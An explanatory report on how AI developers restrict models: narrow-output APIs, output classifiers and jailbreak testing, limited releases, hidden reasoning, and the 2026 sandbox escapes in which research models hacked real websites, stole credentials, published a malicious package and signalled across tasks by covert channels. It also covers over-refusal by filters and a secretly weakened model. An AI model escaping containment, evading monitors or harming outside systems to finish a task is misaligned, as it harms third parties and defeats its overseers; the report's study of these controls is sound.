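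These products lose little from restricted output because the question is the same every time and only a few responses are useful. The bank and the clinic already have ways to act on the answer. Developers can still improve the next version using feedback from people, such as customers who dispute charges and specialists who examine patients.

General-purpose language models now also come in a restricted form. OpenAI released its Decisions API, an interface for other companies' software, as a test version on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a way to use the small model GPT-6 Luna for "questions with bounded answers". Microsoft's documentation for its own version, *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), says it can only give the probability that a condition is true, choose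 from options the developer has listed, or score something on an ordered scale, such as the severity of a complaint. Developers who want a written explanation or a tool call have to use a different interface.

The product closely resembles a low-bandwidth oracle, but it can output more information than it appears to. A choice among four departments carries two bits, and the answer also includes a probability for every department, which adds more. One request can contain 400 questions, so even at one bit per answer, 100 requests would carry as many bits as the 40,000-bit program. GPT-6 Luna almost certainly couldn't output a program that way, though, because it would have to work out the same program again for every bit.

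OpenAI gave speed and cost, not safety, as its reasons for the narrow output, with answers up to ten times faster than the same model gives through the ordinary interface. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news report on the release, gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that price, sorting a million emails of 500 tokens each would cost $50. The price is low partly because the model is small, but it shows that a business can be built on very cheap answers if customers want enough of them.

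Early customers have also found uses for narrow answers. The file-storage company Box used the interface to sort insurance certificates and reported results about five times faster with the same accuracy, though on only 30 cases. Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems, has an agent write commands to repair faults and uses the interface to score each command's risk before running it automatically. The narrow system is then part of a much less restricted one, and because no person checks the score before the repair, an error in those few bits could let a destructive command through.

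### Which tasks lose most

A system with tightly limited output is not viable for work that produces something long and new, such as software, design and most research. It is also not viable for jobs with many interdependent steps, unless a person's time costs little compared with the value of the job. A yes/no oracle could only give occasional advice on such work.

Tight restrictions take little value away from a system that sorts large numbers of similar cases, or from one that produces machine-checked proofs for a buyer who needs to know only whether a theorem is true. A very narrow system can also be worthwhile for rare, expensive choices. Suppose a drug company has two candidate drugs, knows that exactly one works, and must spend $200 million on each trial. Without advice, it has a 50% chance of testing the wrong one first and having to pay for a second trial. A reliable one-bit answer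 would therefore save it $100 million on average. Russell's view that a tightly restricted oracle could be worth trillions of dollars is more plausible for questions like this, but few companies face them often, and they may wait years to learn whether the oracle was right.

Freelance projects allow a compromise because the client needs finished files, not an agent with access to its bank account. An operator can let the agent work in a sandbox and inspect the files once at the end instead of giving 200 approvals along the way. This keeps much of the value, but the files can still carry a lot of information, so the inspection has to be good. In the July tests that 新智元 describes, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and an inspector could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges as a cheaper replacement for human ones, but they overestimated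 GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold.

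## Filters and limited release in commercial products

A developer that sells a language model to millions of people can't inspect every answer, but it can use software to check answers or sell its most capable model to fewer customers. Anthropic did both in 2026, mainly to prevent misuse.

### How an output filter works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) are among the best-documented output filters. Each classifier is a language model trained to estimate the probability that a conversation contains something forbidden. Its developers first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that allows, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not instructions for making chemical weapons. They then use it to generate artificial conversations for training.

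The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads both together, because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. "Heat it gently for an hour" could be a step in making soup or a nerve agent. The classifier checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold at any point, the system blocks the rest of the answer, but the user may already have read part of it.

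Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the newer system begins with a probe, a check that takes much less. While generating each token, the main model computes many internal numbers. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It averages this over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

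The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a separate classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, so its developers can make it very sensitive without annoying many users.

### Where to set the threshold

Developers must choose the score at which the filter blocks a conversation. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a tiny error rate affects far more legitimate users than attackers.

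Suppose a product handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With invented but plausible error rates, three thresholds might work out like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 (80%) | 10,000 (0.01%) | About 13 |
| Medium | 950 (95%) | 50,000 (0.05%) | About 53 |
| Low | 990 (99%) | 1,000,000 (1%) | About 1,010 |

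At the medium threshold, the filter makes the right decision on more than 99.9% of requests, yet 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Moving to the low threshold blocks 40 more harmful requests and 950,000 more harmless ones, or about 24,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That might be justified if the harmful requests could help someone start a pandemic, but not if they are for pirated song lyrics.

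Filters also block harmless requests more often for some users than for others. If these blocks were random, someone who made 50 requests in a session would have a 2.5% chance of at least one block at the medium threshold. In practice, a filter for biological weapons might block a virologist every day and never block a poet.

### What the filters cost

In Anthropic's automated tests of the 2025 system, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they also added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused. The newer system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of requests.

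Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by paying people to attack them. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A break counted as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks | Requests refused |
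|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with two classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is very large, but the differences in security among the last three designs are less certain because they are based on only eight breaks. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final design in about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the paid programme found such jailbreaks for the third design, though this took substantial effort.

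Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that Cunningham and colleagues studied, and to 49% under another. A better attack might avoid this loss.

Developers face a similar trade-off when they train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that, in its coding product, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

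### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public with existing filters. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

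Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and would then charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

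The restriction on Mythos Preview limited who could use the model, not what it could output. Partners could use it even for the hacking tasks that made it dangerous, while everyone else had no access at all. Because the model was general-purpose, the restriction also excluded people with no interest in hacking, such as accountants.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had used the restricted model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and fix flaws, which had become slower than finding them. This limits what a restricted release can achieve, because flaws that defenders have found but not fixed will still be there when attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

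### Fable 5 and the weaker substitute

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to everyone on 9 June, only nine weeks after saying that its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic sold Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, and sold the public Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra filters.

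When Fable 5's filters flag a request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of a refusal. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic said the filters diverted fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would always be told. Companies that connect their own software to the model get a refusal by default, but can choose to have Opus answer instead.

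Diverting a harmless request by mistake does less damage than refusing it, so a developer that diverts requests can set a lower threshold for its filter. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, and it made Fable 5's margin larger than those of earlier models. At launch, the filters diverted almost all biology questions. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the filter. People who never ask about biology were better off with the broad filter than with a delay.

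Anthropic also planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers to requests for help with building advanced language models, without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the outcry that followed. Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model. The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible to users. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in an apology that Willison quotes.

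LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives. Users who can see when a filter acts can learn its limits, so a visible filter has to block more. But a customer who gets a bad answer from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether to rephrase the question, use another product or give up. Avoiding that seems worth some extra false positives.

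### What users lost

The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the filters had diverted his routine work on responding to attacks and examining affected computers. People who do this defensive work were among those with the most to gain from a better model.

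*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, collected results from independent testers. The filters diverted about 8% of the tasks in a broad index run by Artificial Analysis, and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity.

The filters' effect on usefulness depended heavily on whether Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions instead. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus's answers included, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The average customer therefore lost very little, but the product lost most of its usefulness for a biologist whose software had no substitute model.

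Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, still declined to run its private test on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over the questions.

### What the restriction gained

Diverting requests to a weaker model is most useful when the stronger model is far more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which they had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Diverting an attacker to Opus 4.8 therefore cuts the success rate on this task by about 90%, while a student whose question about protein is diverted loses almost nothing.

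The filter also has to detect attackers. In another hacking test, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average 27 turns into tasks that could run for 300 turns, but nobody in that test was trying to evade it. When Anthropic had an automated attacker try to bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their own safeguards.

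Human attackers had little success in the time they had. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. Participants couldn't automate their attempts, and they attacked Opus 4.8 with similar filters rather than Fable 5 itself. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute did better, getting answers to individual hacking questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to finish a long attack, but they were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

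Anthropic says that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims instead to make jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The tests suggest that this more modest goal is achievable, at least for hacking. Nobody has measured how many real attacks the filters have prevented.

The system card also reports safety tests on ordinary requests across 16 areas of Anthropic's rules, most of which the new filters did not cover. Without special instructions, Fable 5 gave harmful help on about 3% of forbidden requests and refused 0.01% of legitimate ones. In Anthropic's own app, where the model had extra instructions to be more careful, the figures were about 1.5% and 0.49%. The added caution halved the rate of harmful help but made refusals of legitimate requests nearly fifty times as common, although both rates remained low.

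### Narrower filters and vetted customers

After a government order took both models off the market for part of June, Anthropic worked to reduce the false positives. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 could interpret laboratory results and help doctors with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology.

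A cut this large suggests that Anthropic could have avoided most of the original diversions with a few more weeks of work. Raising the threshold in June would also have reduced diversions, but it would have let more dangerous requests through. A better classifier can divert fewer harmless requests while also missing fewer dangerous ones.

A more capable model may need stricter filtering, which can offset improvements in the filter. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Its filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic advises users of both Fable models to expect frequent diversions in cybersecurity.

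For professionals in these fields, Anthropic has relied increasingly on vetting. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security workers looser filters at three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into it. It has a similar programme for the life sciences. Vetting helps because it lowers the proportion of harmful requests. If only one in ten million requests from approved hospitals and security firms is harmful, a filter that blocks 0.05% of their harmless requests will block about 5,000 of them for each harmful one it could stop, so a higher threshold for blocking makes sense. However, honest people who can't easily prove who they are, such as independent researchers, still face the stricter filters, and anyone who steals an approved account gets the looser ones.

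### Why customers don't see the raw reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary of it, or nothing. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had hidden the raw reasoning after considering user experience, its competitive advantage and its ability to monitor the model.

One safety motive is to stop leaks from a model's reasoning. A model may work through dangerous details while deciding not to include them in its answer, and a filter that checked only the answer would miss them. The Mythos 5 system card reports that in some tests, including a few on child safety, even the summaries of the model's reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out.

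A less obvious reason to keep a model's reasoning private is that it helps with monitoring. Developers read the reasoning for signs that the model is cheating or pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company tries not to train models on this text, because doing so might teach them to hide their real reasoning. If customers could read all of it, a developer would have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning polite and inoffensive, and keeping the text private removes that reason.

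The commercial motive is to prevent copying. A competitor can train its own model on another model's output, a practice called distillation. Worked-out reasoning is particularly useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic also gives a safety reason for blocking distillation, since a copy might be sold without safeguards. That is a real risk, but blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's sales, and a company would want to do it even if every competitor were careful about safeguards.

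Developers could deal with many of the leaks by running their filters on the reasoning too. They can also let outsiders monitor a model's thoughts without publishing them. Anthropic, for example, asks the organisations that test the hacking ability of its unreleased models to monitor the models' thinking as they work. The safety motives are therefore a better reason to filter the reasoning and never train on it than to withhold it from every customer. If a customer uses a model to prepare tax returns, developers probably withhold the reasoning mainly because they fear copying. When the model gets a return wrong, the customer's accountants have to look for the mistake in a summary that may have left it out.

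## Cutting research models off from the internet, and what it costs

Filters on released models don't protect anyone from a model that its developer is still training or testing. Developers often switch the filters off during tests to measure what the model itself can do, and rely on a sandbox to keep it away from other people's computers. In 2026 that isolation failed, or turned out never to have existed, in tests of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies then cut many of their research models off from the live internet and published some of the drawbacks.

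### Why research models had network access

Customers often give agents jobs that involve the internet, so models need practice using it. They get much of this practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A Ukrainian news report, *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026), gives examples of tasks that OpenAI set its models, in training or in tests. The models had to find obscure statistics, such as the cost of medicines in Australia or the average earnings of Americans with master's degrees in 2014. A model is unlikely to have memorised such figures, so it has to look them up, as it would for a customer.

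Internet access also makes tests more realistic. In a common hacking test, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A real attacker could look things up online, so a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute used to deliberately enable internet access for its hacking tests.

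Convenience mattered too, because researchers run experiments from offices far from the data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the* (2026), said separating data centres from the internet would more or less mean stationing research teams inside them. He doubted that the safety benefits justified such a large burden on a company acting alone.

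### What the models reached

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name.

More incidents came to light in September. Agents working on the look-up tasks had been trying to get into protected databases since at least March. Сизов reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agents had tried to hack four government websites and had succeeded once, writing files to an internal server of the national health system. OpenAI notified dozens of victims, including governments and universities.

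In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security found the agents had accessed data from 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of this data was public. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found two failed hacking attempts and a lot of aggressive probing, but no case in their records where agents had obtained non-public information.

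Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

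In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One of those computers belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped after working out that the company was real.

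In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search did not cover the UK institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

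Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some involved US government sites, and Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but developers run these tests in huge numbers. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 intrusions. The known harm was mainly stolen credentials, exposed records and the work of investigating and repairing the affected systems. A skilled criminal could do much more harm with the same access, but these models were only working to complete a test.

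Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information about their surroundings. By the end of August it also blamed two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The details support this second account. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. Only the newest of the three models stopped, although three cases are too few to show a trend.

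### Closing the connection

Many computers can contact any address that isn't forbidden, but blocking outbound traffic by default limits them to approved addresses. Anthropic set up its computing clusters this way as part of a security drive that began in April. The block could not have prevented the intrusions Anthropic reported in July, because those happened in a partner's environment, outside Anthropic's network.

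Anthropic therefore also asked the organisations that test its unreleased models to follow stricter rules. By default, hacking tests should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every test. They should also check that each task is solvable, since an agent that can't reach its intended target will often look for another. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. This last rule has no downside, and it would have removed one source of the models' confusion.

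OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-written code, and that it added barriers to its research network so that a single break-in would not be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. The strictest rules applied to all hacking-related work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability.

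Despite these measures, another failure occurred on 20 September, when a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved all training of its most advanced models offline a month later, and that Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. The UK institute also no longer enables internet access by default.

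OpenAI's models now search and browse stored copies of web pages, so their requests don't have to reach the real websites. As a result, a model can't use web addresses to send information out, and it can't damage a site, however aggressively it searches.

A stored copy of the web works well for looking up the average earnings of graduates in 2014, but less well for today's news, and it can't process an order or respond to a completed form. According to Ammon News, OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet, which could let a model practise such tasks, but someone has to build a simulated shop that behaves enough like a real one. Neither company has published a comparison of models trained on stored pages with models trained on the live web, so the effect on the models' abilities is unknown.

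OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. The agents found flaws that let some escape their sandboxes and others pass signals between tasks that were supposed to be separate, using covert channels of the kind that worried Lampson in 1973. OpenAI sent fixes to the open-source projects whose software it uses and added monitoring for the hidden signals. The company said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to discover currently unknown flaws. It also said complete isolation isn't yet possible because staff need some outside connections to run and monitor the tests.

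### Noticing when isolation fails

An unmonitored sandbox can fail for months before anyone notices. Anthropic discovered its first three incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April, and took about seven months to find the January incident. Two of the three organisations in the July report had not noticed the intrusions either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI oversight, found evidence of some of OpenAI's incidents within weeks by searching poorly secured web services. Сизов writes that this raises questions about when OpenAI should have known about them. If outsiders could find the traces so quickly, better isolation alone was not enough. California, which has sued OpenAI, counts at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments.

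OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. It acknowledged in a November publication that the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

The monitoring that OpenAI described in August starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, much like the probe in Anthropic's output filter. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they had to pause the work.

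That could add up to an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's package was online. By November OpenAI had made the response much faster. The system now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a job to halt. If the stopping system becomes unavailable, output from the most advanced research models also stops.

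Anthropic built a classifier intended to intervene before any harm occurs. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Using such a classifier during training is harder, because penalising the actions it catches may teach the model to favour the actions it misses. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid encouraging evasion.

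The September failure suggests that detection helps. Monitors caught OpenAI's research model using the connection, and the company paused its most advanced training the same day. But detection can fail. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a whole set of test runs that had internet access, including the one from January.

Isolation and monitoring don't address why a model would attack a stranger's computer to pass a test. Anthropic suspects that training on tasks that reward cheating is part of the cause. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models. Removing such tasks from training should therefore make escapes less likely, though Anthropic doesn't think they are the only cause.

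### The disclosed costs

| Company | Measure | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Delay to its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of research models that use tools | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored |
| OpenAI | Second pause, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
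| OpenAI | Attacks on its own barriers by teams of models | Hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Anthropic | Transfer of staff to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 product engineers |
| Anthropic | Pause in product development | Most new features |
| Anthropic | Pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Suspension of live internet access in internal evaluations | From 9 October |

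The 20% figure is the most useful because it can be applied to other projects. If a training run uses $50 million of inference compute (the computing power a model uses to produce output), monitoring at this rate adds $10 million, though OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between types of work. Anthropic's newer output filter adds only about 1% to computing costs, but it only has to recognise forbidden topics in a conversation, while OpenAI's monitors have to follow long sequences of actions and judge whether an agent is doing something unauthorised.

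The other figures are harder to convert into dollars. If each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $500,000 a year and spent three months on the new work, the total would be about $19 million, less than Claude Code alone was earning every three days in February. The delay to new features may well have cost more. Every 100 billion tokens OpenAI used to attack its own barriers would cost $4 million at the price Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2 output, but OpenAI presumably pays much less to run its own models.

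OpenAI hasn't said how much its pauses cost, only that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, but neither stopped all work. Smaller training runs continued during the summer. More delays may follow, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

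Public failures prompted much of this spending, but not all. Anthropic moved its engineers and paused features in the drive that began in April, after concluding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its policy already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level of hacking ability, and it thought Astra might have. But OpenAI also says it halted some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and its second pause directly followed the September failure. Neither company took its models off the live internet until after the incidents became public.

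Anthropic was also slow to present itself as needing to pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

### Research models and customers' models

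OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the largest restrictions where no customer was waiting for the output. OpenAI kept working on customer products through the summer pause. On 29 September, while training of its most advanced models was halted because one of them had reached the internet, OpenAI added a web browser to the agents it sells to other companies.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. After a model passes further tests, OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, and customers get it after more tests. The strictest limits therefore apply to the models that the company knows least about. Customers are still affected, because OpenAI has delayed some releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until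 it could meet its own safety standards.

OpenAI's offline rule is also less drastic than the separation Adler thought too expensive. Its researchers don't have to relocate, because the company kept the connections they need to run and watch their experiments. The rule is therefore a poor guide to the cost of complete isolation.

It is an even poorer guide to how much usefulness customers' agents would lose if they were taken offline. A stored copy of an airline's website may be good enough for training, but an agent that can see only the copy can't buy a ticket. Monitoring is much easier to carry over from research to products. In the freelance tests described earlier, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each project. If the full $150 went on inference, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add $30, compared with $100 for a technician to approve 200 steps. By November OpenAI was monitoring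 most outside use of its models as well as its own, and its customers' agents could still browse the live web.

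## How competition loosens restrictions

Suppose two companies sell similar AI agents, and each requires a person to approve whatever its agents do outside a sandbox. While both keep this restriction, each earns $500 million a year. If one drops it, customers who want faster work switch to that company, which then earns $800 million while its rival earns $100 million. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, accidents and lawsuits reduce their profits, and each earns $300 million.

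| | Rival restricts | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Company restricts | Earns 5 | Earns 1 |
| Company loosens | Earns 8 | Earns 3 |

A company can earn 8 instead of 5 by loosening the restriction if its rival keeps it, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival loosens it too. Both companies therefore loosen the restriction and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept it. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

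If the penalty for loosening is more than 3, both companies keep the restriction and neither incurs the penalty. With a penalty of 3.5, for example, loosening earns 4.5 against a rival that restricts, compared with 5 for restricting, and −0.5 against a rival that loosens, compared with 1. With a penalty of 2.5, only one company keeps the restriction. Loosening still earns more against a rival that restricts (5.5 compared with 5), but restricting earns more against a rival that has already loosened (1 compared with 0.5).

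### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 that takes no precautions and whose AI is certain to cause a disaster.

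The maximum capability, *μ*, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Skipping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point rarely decides the race if capabilities range up to 10, but it nearly always does if they range up to 0.1.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

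Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three assumptions about what the teams know. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so every team chooses this level, up to a maximum of 1.

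In the second setting, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Stronger teams take more precautions, and the strongest still wins.

In the third case, everyone has full information, and the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it took more precautions, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer and would think the risk worthwhile. When enmity (*e*) is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

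Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

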